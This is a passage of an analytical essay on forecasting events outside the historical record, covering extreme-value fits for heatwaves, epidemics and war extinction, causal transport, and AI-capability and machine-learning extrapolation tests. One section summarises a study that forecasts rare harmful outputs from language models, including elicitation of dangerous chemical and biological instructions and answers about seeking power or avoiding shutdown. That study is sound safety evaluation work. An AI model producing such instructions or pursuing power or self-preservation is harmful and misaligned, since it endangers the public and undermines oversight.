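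An earlier team facing the same problem added the 2021 temperatures to the data and got a return period of about 1,000 years. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues found that this made the curve cover 2021 but fit the other years worse. They concluded that the heatwave came from a different process, a combination of a stalled high-pressure system, moist air from the Pacific and very dry soil. If so, no curve fitted to ordinary summers could have given its probability.

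Risser (2024), in *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves*, points to a less fundamental cause, which is analysing each weather station separately. The study held out about 1,540 record-shattering temperatures from around the world and tested whether they fell below limits fitted to the remaining data. When each station was analysed separately, only 16.2 per cent were very likely to be within the limit, compared with 85.7 per cent under a model that also used data from neighbouring stations. The 38°C recorded at Nanaimo, British Columbia, during the 2021 heatwave was very likely to be within the limit only under the second model.

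Pooling improved the results without setting the limit so high that it would contain every event. The pooled model usually put the limit at 4 to 5 standard deviations above a typical yearly maximum, while some single-station fits allowed temperatures more than 20 standard deviations above it. A place's worst possible weather has probably not occurred in its 70 years of data, but similar weather may have occurred at a neighbouring place, so pooling helps by adding more cases. Even with pooling, the best estimate of the probability was still zero for 51 of the events, with or without climate change.

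### Pandemics and the mean that would not settle

For global wars and epidemics, there is only one world's historical record to estimate from. Cirillo and Taleb collected 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed at least 1,000 people. The largest was the Black Death, with an estimated 137.5 million deaths. About a third of the epidemics killed more than 200,000 people, and for these the estimated shape parameter of the tail was 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. Far out in such a tail, an epidemic is about 65 per cent as likely to exceed twice a given death toll as to exceed the toll itself. With a shape parameter of 0.2, it would be 3 per cent as likely.

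When the shape is 1 or more, the average is infinite. The chance of a larger epidemic falls so slowly that the rare giants keep adding to the average, and in practice the average of the record goes on rising as the record gets longer. Deaths can't be infinite, though, because no epidemic can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale before fitting the curve:

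z = L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L))

Here y is the death toll, L is the minimum of 1,000 deaths and H is the world population, 7.7 billion in 2020. The formula hardly changes the observed tolls, raising the Black Death's by about 1 per cent, but it maps a toll equal to the world population to infinity. They fitted the generalised Pareto distribution to z and converted the result back into deaths. The estimated average for epidemics above 200,000 deaths was 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. They concluded that past averages understate the risk and that policymakers should not compare pandemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, whose yearly totals vary little.

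Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, objects that nothing justifies this formula over many others. Keeping the same fat tail but ending it in other ways gave averages from 2.7 to 29.9 million. The highest figure came from a simplified version of Cirillo and Taleb's method, which takes all the probability the fat tail gives to death tolls above the world population and assigns it to a toll of exactly the world population. About 1 in 700 of the large epidemics then kills everyone, and those account for over a third of the average. Corral sees no physical reason to make extinction so likely, since epidemics tend to die out long before they reach everyone.

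The record can't show which curve is right, because most of the curves diverge only above about a billion deaths, and Corral calculates that a sample of 72 epidemics would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of containing even one that large. Corral advises researchers to stop calculating averages for such events and use other measures of risk. That criticism is convincing for the figure of 20.1 million. It is weaker against Cirillo and Taleb's warning, because in every version the average depends on events larger than those on record.

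### The dispute over extinction by war

The disagreement is far wider over whether a war could kill everyone. Stephen Clare, a writer on the risks of great-power conflict, put the chance at about 1 per cent over 77 years, or 0.012 per cent a year. He used a power law, a curve in which doubling the death toll always cuts the chance by the same factor. Vasco Grilo challenged this estimate in *Can a war cause human extinction?*, using data on combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 and assuming that an equal number of civilians died. Wars killed about 0.3 per cent of the world's population in the worst year of that record, so extinction would be more than 300 times larger.

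Grilo fitted 111 types of curve to the deadliest tenth of years. The best power law gave almost the same annual extinction risk as Clare's, 0.0122 per cent. The best generalised Pareto curve had a negative shape parameter and an upper limit below extinction, so it gave a risk of zero. Grilo's preferred figure was the median of the 100 best fits, about 6 in 10^14 a year.

Among 102 of Grilo's curves that each explained at least 99.7 per cent of the variation in the past data, the yearly chance of extinction ranged from zero to 15.7 per cent. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, said that a high score of this kind does not indicate a good fit for fat-tailed data. He added that extreme value theory holds only in the limit, and that nobody can tell how close 200 years of wars come to that limit. Grilo also fitted the curves to the logarithms of the death rates, which need not follow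 the generalised Pareto law even when the death rates do.

A follow-up by Grilo, *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), used a longer record that included civilian deaths. With that record, the ranking of the power law and the generalised Pareto curve reversed.

| Curve | Yearly chance of extinction, from 1816–2014 data | From 1400–2000 data |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.0122% | 0 |
| Generalised Pareto | 0 | 0.035% |
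| Median of many curves | 6 in 10^14 | 0 |

The longer record is also less certain. It misses most early conflicts, and Grilo corrected for this using an admitted guess from Peter Brecke, who collected the data. Brecke guessed that the figures for 1400 capture only 3 to 5 per cent of the deaths.

Grilo put more trust in power laws fitted only to the deadliest years. A fit to nearly half of the years again gave about 0.012 per cent a year, but a fit to the top 32 gave 9 in 10^12. The second figure is so much lower because the curve of past death rates bends down sharply above 0.1 per cent of the population. Clauset had already warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a bend, since chance alone often produces one when the true curve is a power law. The deadliest years in this record also come from the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, so the 32 data points may contain little more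 information than a single war.

The choice of the median matters as much as any of the fits. One commenter argued that only one of the curves can be right, so the overall chance of extinction is their average, weighted by credibility. If the power law gets 1 per cent of the weight, the average is at least 1.2 in a million a year, about 20 million times Grilo's median. Grilo replied that an average practically ignores the lowest estimates. Grilo also objected to Clare's figure without relying on curve-fitting. For extinction to be that likely, any war that killed a tenth of humanity in a year would need at least a 14.8 per cent chance of killing everyone, which Grilo considers far too high.

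That is a reason to give the power law less weight, and Clare thought it had some force, but it doesn't justify giving the power law almost no weight. Averaging is the right calculation here, and the answer depends on how firmly one can rule out the fat tail. The data on past wars can't rule it out. Grilo acknowledges that the estimates could easily be wrong by many factors of ten, and Clauset said such calculations "are fun, but they are not science".

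### When the next event comes from a new process

Every estimate of this kind assumes that future events come from the same process as past ones. Engelke and colleagues explicitly assume that a new point comes from the same distribution as the data, even if it is far from them. Extreme value theory therefore covers rare events produced by the same process, but the theorem does not cover events from a new process, which is a conditional shift.

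A moderate change in the process has a large effect on the extremes. Suppose deforestation doubles the scale parameter for the river's floods from 20 to 40, while the shape parameter stays at zero and the river still passes 100 once in ten years. Floods above 120 become 1.6 times as frequent, which would take decades to notice. Floods above 200 become 12 times as frequent, with their return period dropping from 1,480 years to 122.

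Weapons may have changed the process of war in the same way. No army in 1816 could have killed everyone on Earth, and much of the record comes from wars fought with similarly limited weapons. Grilo answers that weapons improved enormously between 1400 and 2000 without any clear rise in the share of humanity killed each year, and that it would take extraordinary evidence to justify a much higher risk. Clare suggested that nuclear weapons might be such evidence. The long record shows that deadlier weapons need not mean deadlier wars, perhaps because they also deter. But it contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and none with engineered pathogens or autonomous weapons, so it provides very little evidence about how such a war would end.

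The assumption is even weaker for AI. A commenter asked Grilo whether one could fit a curve to deaths from cars and factory machines and conclude that AI, being another machine, almost certainly can't cause extinction. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake and suggested that the extinction of species by new competitors was a better comparison, but still held that past wars are good evidence about a war fought with AI. Both judgements depend on what causes the deaths, which the fitted curves don't show.

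### Rare behaviour in language models

Extreme value methods are more promising when the forecaster can generate as many cases as needed. For example, a developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict what will happen in the large deployment from the small test.

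A model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that it refuses almost every time may still succeed once in a million attempts. Jones and colleagues measure this chance, which they call the elicitation probability, for each test query, then extrapolate from the ten highest values. Their method assumes that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold, where p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries.

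Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. If it shrinks by the same factor again, the worst query in 10,000 should have an exponent of 2.67 and succeed about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. The developer gets this warning even if the model refused every request in the test. Small chances also add up across users. If 100,000 people each send a query with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent.

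Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 72 per cent of cases. Underestimates, which give false reassurance, made up 34 per cent of forecasts, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with an average error of 5 percentage points, though a model's answers to such questions may not match its actions.

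This is better evidence than any reanalysis of a past disaster, because the researchers could compare many forecasts with outcomes. However, they fixed the shape parameter at zero on a transformed scale, the same kind of assumption that failed in Vargas. Here the forecasts tended to overestimate the risk, but another behaviour or model could have a different tail, and the paper suggests testing the fit for each forecast.

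The tests went up to about a thousand times the size of the original sample. A deployment with billions of queries would need a much longer extrapolation, which nobody could check in advance. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source and did not study what happens when the two differ. Real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and users find new uses for a model after its release. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure during deployment and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. A developer can do that because most failures are small and leave time to respond, unlike a war that kills everyone.

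## Carrying evidence to a new case through its causes

A curve fitted to past events is no longer justified when a new process starts producing events of that kind. But some of the old causes may still operate, and a forecaster who knows how they work can sometimes predict a case unlike any on record. The forecast then depends on whether the same causes produce the outcome in the old cases and the new one.

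### Forecasting riders for a railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway (BART) was under construction in San Francisco, so there was no base rate for how many commuters would choose it. Planners mostly used "gravity models", which estimate the traffic between two zones from their size and the travel time between them. These models capture little of why a person takes the bus instead of the car, so they were poorly suited to a new kind of transport.

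The economist Daniel McFadden, who tells the story in ACCESS (2002), a transport magazine, modelled the choices of individual travellers. His team surveyed commuters before the railway opened and estimated how their choices depended on things like cost, waiting time and the walk to the stop. In the type of model he used, each option gets a score V based on these attributes, and

share choosing option i = exp(Vᵢ) / sum of exp(V) over all options

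Suppose driving scores 1 and the bus scores 0. The formula then predicts that 73 per cent of commuters will drive. If a planned train's speed, fare and distance from people's homes give it a score of 0.5, the formula predicts that 31 per cent will take it, even though nobody has ridden it yet. This is possible because commuters' choices already show how they feel about fares and waiting. When the target is described by the attributes that affect people's choices, it becomes a new combination of attributes they have responded to before.

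| Journeys to work | Predicted share (%) | Actual share, 1975 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| Carpool | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 59.9 |

The official forecast had been about 15 per cent of work trips. BART forecast 258,500 riders for 1975, but according to ACCESS the actual number was 131,400.

McFadden admits that his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They had overestimated how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. Their forecast was off by 0.1 percentage points for BART and by 4.1 for driving alone, so its accuracy on BART was partly luck. But even a 4-point error would have been less than half the official forecast's error, so the method deserves some of the credit.

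### When a causal diagram permits the transfer

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out conditions under which a causal finding from one population holds in another, which they call transportability. They complain that researchers like to list "threats" to generalising a result but rarely state the assumptions that would justify generalising it, because stated assumptions invite criticism.

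Their main tool is the selection diagram, which starts as an ordinary causal diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The researcher then adds a node marked S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. If S has no arrow to a variable, the researcher is assuming that the same mechanism determines that variable in both populations.

Suppose a certain kind of technology caused harm in 10 per cent of regulated industries and 40 per cent of unregulated ones. A forecaster draws arrows from the technology and from regulation to harm. An S points to regulation, because the target may have more or less of it. No S points to harm, which means that a regulated industry is as safe in the target as a regulated industry was in the past. Under these assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim's transport formula is

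P*(harm | do(technology)) = Σ P(harm | do(technology), z) × P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target, and z is the group, here regulated or unregulated. The "do" means that someone introduces the technology, as in an experiment, rather than observing where it is already in use. The formula weights the effect in each group by that group's share of the target. In the past, 80 per cent of industries were regulated, so the overall rate of harm was 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40, or 16 per cent. In the target only 20 per cent are regulated, so the forecast is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 40, or 34 per cent.

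This is the same arithmetic as reweighting under covariate shift, but the diagram also gives a reason to reweight by one variable rather than another. Suppose nobody recorded regulation, only whether an industry published accident reports. In the past, all regulated industries and no others published them, but publishing had no effect on safety. In the target, only 20 per cent publish. If this is because fewer industries are regulated, the right forecast is still 34 per cent. If 80 per cent are still regulated but most have stopped publishing, the right forecast is 16 per cent.

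The recorded data look the same in both situations, so the forecaster has to find out why publication fell. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York. In their example, language skills serve as a proxy for age. They conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

The technology may also change the mix of regulated and unregulated industries. If 80 per cent of industries are regulated today, but most of those that adopt the technology escape the rules by doing so, the forecaster needs the mix after adoption. Today's mix would again give 16 per cent, which is too low.

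Now suppose that 20 per cent of the target's industries are regulated, 50 per cent are unregulated and AI systems run the other 30 per cent without human managers. No past industry was like that. The formula becomes

0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × ? = 22 + 0.3 × ?

The missing term is the rate of harm in the new group. It could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so the forecast could be anything from 22 to 52 per cent. The historical data no longer overlap with the new group, and the diagram doesn't supply the missing rate.

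More causal knowledge might supply the missing rate. If regulation prevents harm only by making inspections frequent, and inspectors will visit the AI-run industries as often as regulated ones, then the missing rate is 10 per cent and the forecast is 25 per cent. McFadden's model filled its gap in the same way, by replacing a label ("train") with the attributes that mattered. But the forecaster now has to defend the claim that inspections matter in the same way with no human manager to respond to them.

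At the extreme, an S points to every variable, so the past and the target share no mechanisms and past findings contribute nothing. Anyone who says that AI differs from earlier technologies in every relevant way is in effect assuming this diagram, and should be able to justify each arrow.

### Climate projections and their inputs

Global temperatures had shown no clear rise for about three decades when the first modern projections of warming appeared in 1970. Extending that trend would have predicted little change, but the modellers relied on the physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat.

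*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections with the warming observed after they were published. Ten were consistent with the observations, four predicted too much warming and three predicted too little.

A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because its inputs are. The main input is forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. Forcing depends on future emissions, and so on economic growth and policy, which climate physics doesn't cover. Only about nine of the 17 projections had a forcing within the range of later estimates. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming for a given amount of forcing:

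implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

If the temperature rises by 0.6°C while forcing rises by 1.2 watts, the result is 1.85°C. A model that projected twice as much of both would give the same result, so it would pass this test but fail the one on temperature. Fourteen of the 17 projections passed, including a 1988 scenario that James Hansen's team had considered perhaps the most plausible of its three. That scenario projected too much warming over time, but its response to forcing was consistent with observations.

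The test is fairly lenient, since a projection counts as consistent unless the difference is statistically significant. Some early models also benefited from errors that cancelled out. They ignored the time the oceans take to warm, which exaggerated the response, but they also counted only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a single success like BART, because several teams made the projections over three decades, before anyone knew the outcome.

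Warming should be roughly proportional to forcing when forcing changes slowly, but a sudden change, such as one caused by a volcanic eruption, does not produce an equally sudden change in temperature.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that used a new kind of fuel. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, the designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons and got 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

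For decades, the usual explanation was that the designers had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7 and release tritium, which feeds the fusion. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* likewise attributes the error to how much the lithium fuel added to the yield. If this explanation were correct, it would show how a prediction can fail when the causal model behind it is incomplete.

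Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, conclude that the lithium-7 explanation is false. Physicists did know little about the reaction. A paper published on the day of the test estimated one form of it at about a sixth of the figure Los Alamos reached for the reaction by July. But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. Livermore scientists got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick speculate that something else in the original calculation was wrong, perhaps its description of how the materials behaved under extreme conditions, but say that the real reason may never be fully understood.

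People who understood the physics well enough to build the bomb were wrong about its power by a factor of about two, and 70 years later nobody can say which part of the calculation failed. If the cause had been a single missing reaction, the lesson would have been to check the list of reactions more carefully. The lithium story is also a warning, because people repeated this plausible mechanism for decades before these calculations showed how little it contributed.

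### The extrapolator's circle

To apply a finding to a new case, a forecaster has to know that the mechanism works the same way there. Learning this may require so much knowledge of the new case that the old evidence becomes unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a simple version. Suppose X causes Z and Z causes Y in one population. To confirm that the same chain operates in another, a researcher would have to show that X causes Z and Z causes Y there, which would already answer whether X causes Y in that population.

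The transport formula doesn't remove the circularity, because Pearl and Bareinboim assume that the researcher already knows which mechanisms the two populations share. They admit that this is more demanding than drawing a causal diagram for one population. In an example from Khosrowi, extra tutoring improves the effect of lessons on test scores in one school system, but in another it lowers pupils' scores because classmates look down on those who need it. Adjusting for the number of pupils with tutors would then move the forecast in the wrong direction.

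Steel replies in *Across the Boundaries* (2008) that researchers need to compare only the stages of the chain where a difference is likely, and preferably a late stage through which any effect has to pass. If the cause still has an effect at that stage, no earlier difference blocked it. He calls this method comparative process tracing.

His main example, which Trott describes in detail in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, concerns aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. They cause cancer in rats, but studies did not find the same effect in mice. Giving them to people in a trial would be unethical, so researchers needed to know which animal was the better guide to humans. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the next phase, mice broke down the poison very effectively, whereas rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the kind of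 mutation seen in rats. Researchers concluded that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole process in a living person.

Khosrowi objects that this case was easier than most forecasts. People had already eaten contaminated food, and those exposed had more liver cancer. The open question was whether the cause was aflatoxin or hepatitis B, which was common in the same populations. It is harder to forecast the effect of something nobody in the target population has experienced. For example, free bed nets prevent malaria only if people hang them up, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If no one in a place has ever received a net, data from that place can't show what people there would do with one. Researchers could find out by handing out nets there, but they would then be measuring the effect directly and wouldn't need to extrapolate.

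Other philosophers disagree about how much Steel's method achieves. Khosrowi notes that Julian Reiss has questioned whether it avoided the circle even for aflatoxins. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, Guala calls it the best analysis of such inferences so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may succeed without process tracing.

Khosrowi suggests testing whatever parts of the mechanism one can. Researchers could check whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a net. The answers might be wrong or strategic, but they are better than hoping the two places are alike.

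This seems right, and it makes the circle less damaging. The circle still rules out certainty, but a forecaster can learn something by checking part of a chain, especially if that part fails. If the insecticide doesn't kill local mosquitoes, the nets can't reduce malaria that way, however residents use them. A finding that it does kill them is less conclusive, because another step in the chain could still fail.

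Sometimes the intervention changes the mechanism. Steel uses an example from the anthropologist James Scott, who studied a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first both landowners and labourers earned more. But growing two crops required faster harvesting, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire workers. Labourers' wages suffered, and landowners cut back on the feasts and harvest bonuses they had used to secure workers for later years. A correct model of the old village would not have predicted this, because the second crop changed people's reasons for depending on one another. AI could likewise change the labour market in ways that a correct model of today's market would not predict.

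### What theory can add when there is no history

Morrow defended theory in *Officers King and Zeng and the Case of the Unsupported Counterfactual* (2007), using the example of a universe in which light travels at 30 miles per hour. King and Zeng doubt that many theories are strong enough to support extrapolation. They also object when researchers present a conclusion as supported by history when it came from a theory that readers were never shown.

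King and Zeng also point out that the physicist Lene Hau slowed light to 38 miles per hour in a laboratory in 1999. This is less relevant than it looks, because Morrow's example depends on the universal speed limit, which is the speed of light in empty space. Hau slowed light inside a special medium and left that limit unchanged. King and Zeng concede in a footnote that a speed of 30 miles per hour would be "an incredible stretch" of the theory near the Earth and becomes credible only inside exotic materials.

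Two cases with similar numbers can therefore be quite different if the numbers have different causes. An economy in which paid hours fall by 30 per cent because people want more leisure is a poor guide to one in which they fall by about as much because machines do the work.

### Mechanisms that could support a forecast about AI

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) applies a similar argument to AI's abilities. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do at least moderately well, but argues that it misleads about tasks that AI can't yet do at all. Erdil expects most of the future economic gains to come from these tasks.

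Past forecasts illustrate the problem. In an influential 2013 paper on which jobs computers could take over, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could perform a task only if a programmer could specify rules for it. Later systems learned to do many tasks for which no one had written rules. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text.

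Erdil mainly criticizes an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add about 0.7 per cent to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models can affect about 20 per cent of tasks, and automation is worth the cost for 23 per cent of those, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Savings of 15 per cent on these tasks raise productivity on them by 17.6 per cent, so the overall gain is about 0.8 per cent. Erdil considers this reasonable for better versions of existing language models, but not for systems that can do new kinds of work.

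Even if AI could affect every task, the gain would be only about 4 per cent if the other figures stayed the same. For a much larger forecast, more of the automation would also have to be worthwhile, or the savings where it happens would have to be bigger. All of these figures are based on the technology available when the researchers made their estimates.

Erdil's alternative starts from what a task requires. The human brain shows that about 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to perform any cognitive task a person can do. Thirty years at that rate come to about 10²⁴ operations, which should be enough for training. By early 2025, AI developers could already match both figures and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from. They still lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced that algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit derived from thermodynamics.

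To turn this into a probability, Erdil assumes that the computing needed to find such an algorithm is equally likely to fall in any power of ten from the amount developers had already used up to 10⁴⁵ operations. They had probably used 10²⁶ to 10³⁰. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, a chance of 16 to 20 per cent. Erdil rounds this to 20 per cent and halves it in case the model is wrong. He then argues that the real chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be significantly higher than 10 per cent, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

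The upper end of that range comes from biology and physics, and the lower end from the computing that developers had already used. The assumption that every power of ten in between is equally likely comes from neither. It is a prior, as in Davidson's forecasts, and it has a large effect. If the search needs at most 10³⁶ operations, and developers have already used 10³⁰, the same thousandfold increase gives a 50 per cent chance. The brain shows that a machine could in principle do the task with certain resources, but not when someone will find out how.

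Erdil also lists failed extrapolations without counting how often reasoning from first principles has failed. The most prominent success might be Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, but that date has not arrived. The argument against extrapolating from tasks that AI can't do is still sound. If every system so far has scored zero on a task, a trend line through the scores stays at zero, however close developers are to solving it.

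Knowing what AI can do still leaves the question of employment. Suppose a technology automates 30 of every 100 paid hours, and the displaced workers find other paid work for a share r of those hours. Then

fall in paid hours = 30 × (1 − r)

If r is 0.9, paid hours fall by 3 in 100. If it is 0.5, they fall by 15. The formula applies to AI as well as to tractors because it is simple accounting. But the value of r may not carry over to AI, because it depends on whether there are jobs that machines can't do more cheaply than people. Such jobs always existed in the invented record. A selection diagram for AI would therefore have an S pointing to r.

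Very few of the mechanisms that matter for AI are understood well enough to support a numerical forecast this far outside the historical data. The physics of computation is one, and forecasters can use it to work out how much energy a given chip needs for a given calculation. People's responses to price and convenience are another, as long as the new option differs from old ones only in attributes people have already faced. Forecasters might use these responses to predict how many customers will choose a cheaper AI service for a familiar task. Economists also have good reason to expect that firms will automate more as automation gets cheaper, but this gives only the direction of the change, not its size.

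Nobody has comparable knowledge of how quickly new kinds of work appear when machines can do most of the old ones, or of how governments would respond. The behaviour of AI systems more capable than the people supervising them is at least as uncertain. A forecaster can still use the accounting formula to calculate what would follow from each value of r, but can't tell from the history of earlier machines which value to expect.

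## Tests of models beyond their own data

A forecaster who doesn't know the mechanism can still test how well fitted models predict outside the range of their data. The usual test is to withhold the extreme cases from a record with known outcomes, fit the model to the rest, and score its predictions for the withheld cases. Engineering and weather forecasting suit such tests because they have enough cases to fit a model without the extreme ones.

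### Twelve methods on seven engineering problems

Lawal and colleagues tested 12 methods on seven public data sets, at three levels of difficulty. In the easiest test, the new cases came from the same range as the past ones. In the next, they were skewed towards one end of the range but still overlapped with the past cases.

For five of the data sets, the hardest test was pure extrapolation. Models trained only on concrete cured for up to 28 days had to predict the strength of older concrete, and models trained on a power plant's cooler three quarters of hours had to predict its output in the hottest quarter. In the other two data sets, the features stayed mostly within their old range, but the relationship between the features and the outcome changed. Simulated jet engines developed a new kind of fault, and the roadside air-quality sensor operated through its first winter.

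Each method gave an interval meant to contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the intervals from six of the methods contained it, averaged over the data sets.

| Method | Same range (%) | Partial shift (%) | Hard shift (%) | Width of interval under hard shift (% of the whole range of outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 88 | 81 | 40 | 15 |
| Random forest | 93 | 92 | 55 | 26 |
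| Five neural networks combined | 96 | 91 | 60 | 41 |
| Gaussian process | 93 | 87 | 70 | 56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96 | 94 | 75 | 67 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 96 | 95 | 88, where it answered | 36, where it answered |

Within the range, all four conformal methods covered at least 94.6 per cent of outcomes on every data set. Under hard shift, coverage fell to between 40 and 75 per cent for the 11 methods that always give an interval, although the intervals were meant to cover 95 per cent of outcomes. Most of the fall came from the five extrapolations, where coverage averaged 46 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the engines and the sensor.

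Even under the partial shift, the combined neural networks' intervals contained 91 per cent of outcomes overall but only 81 per cent in the worst subgroup. For three of the data sets, the worst subgroup was the one furthest from the past cases, where an engineer would most need the interval.

### Three ways to be wrong about the same building

Models trained on simulated buildings with glazing ratios of up to 25 per cent had to predict the heating load at 40 per cent, which averaged 25.4 kilowatt-hours per square metre. In one run, two tree-based methods predicted 22.8, the figure they had learned at 25 per cent, and their intervals also stayed the same beyond that ratio. Across all runs, no tree-based method's intervals contained more than 4 per cent of the outcomes. Conformal adjustment didn't help because it widens an interval by an amount learned from cases where the interval was in the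 right place.

The Gaussian process reverted towards its prior and predicted 21.9, further from the truth than the trees, but its interval widened. With the default kernel, its intervals on data about ships' engines covered every outcome but were too wide to be useful, at twice the whole range of outcomes. Choosing the kernel by its performance on past data cut coverage to 80 per cent on the engine data but raised it from 8 to 48 per cent on the buildings.

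The combined neural networks continued the trend and came closest, at 24.5. Across the data sets, the networks' predictions differed more where their errors were larger, so the width of their intervals was a fair guide to which predictions were worst. But the intervals were too narrow and covered only 60 per cent of outcomes under hard shift.

Lawal and colleagues tuned each method's settings using only past data, as a real forecaster would have to. Settings that did better on past data also tended to do better within the range and under partial shift. Under hard shift, however, the correlation between past and new performance was only 0.04, and the tuned settings beat the defaults in 49 per cent of cases.

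Weighted conformal prediction, the only method that could decline to make a prediction, gave no finite interval for 85 per cent of the cases under hard shift and 98 per cent of those in the five extrapolations. Declining is the right response to a lack of comparable cases. For the older concrete, however, the method gave finite intervals for 3 per cent of cases, and only 67 per cent of those intervals contained the outcome.

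The tests found no systematic difference in quality among the methods that always give a prediction, though seven data sets could reveal only a large one. Accuracy depended heavily on the problem. Under hard shift, the typical prediction error grew 1.4-fold for the power plant and 70-fold for yacht hulls, whose resistance to the water rises steeply above a certain speed. The data from slower hulls contained no information about how steep the rise would be.

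### Hiding the strongest hurricanes

Physics-based weather models solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere. AI models instead learn from decades of weather data, usually ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. An AI model might learn enough physics from ordinary storms to forecast stronger ones than any in its training data.

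Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether the weather model FourCastNet could forecast storms stronger than those in its training data. They retrained it after removing every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. They then used it to forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For comparison, they trained other versions on the full record and on an equally short record that kept the strong storms.

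In almost all the comparison versions' forecasts of Hurricane Lee in 2023, the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5, although about a day late. The version trained without strong storms kept the pressure above 980 for all five days, and so forecast a moderate Category 3 storm. When the researchers started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Nothing in its output indicated a problem with these forecasts.

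The same version predicted the storms' paths about as well as the others did, because a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare. It was also equally good on ordinary weather and weak storms, so no one could have told from its usual scores that it would fail on strong storms.

In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, from the training data. The model then did much better on Category 5 storms in that basin because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. It forecast that all the Category 5 storms would intensify, and many of its forecasts went well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the version trained on all the data.

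Even without strong tropical storms, the training data contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 hurricane's, so the hurricane's pressure was well within the range of the data. These storms did not help the model forecast the hurricane, however. They get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas a hurricane draws on the heat released by condensing water vapour.

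This is strong evidence because the researchers controlled the model's training data. It concerns one fairly early AI model and one kind of weather, though Sun and colleagues expect other models that learn in the same way to share the limitation. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared newer AI models with a physics-based system on 178 tropical cyclones and found that those in operational use improved the forecasts in several respects. But the training data for those models included strong storms, so their success doesn't show whether a model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data.

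### Are AI models worse at record-breaking weather?

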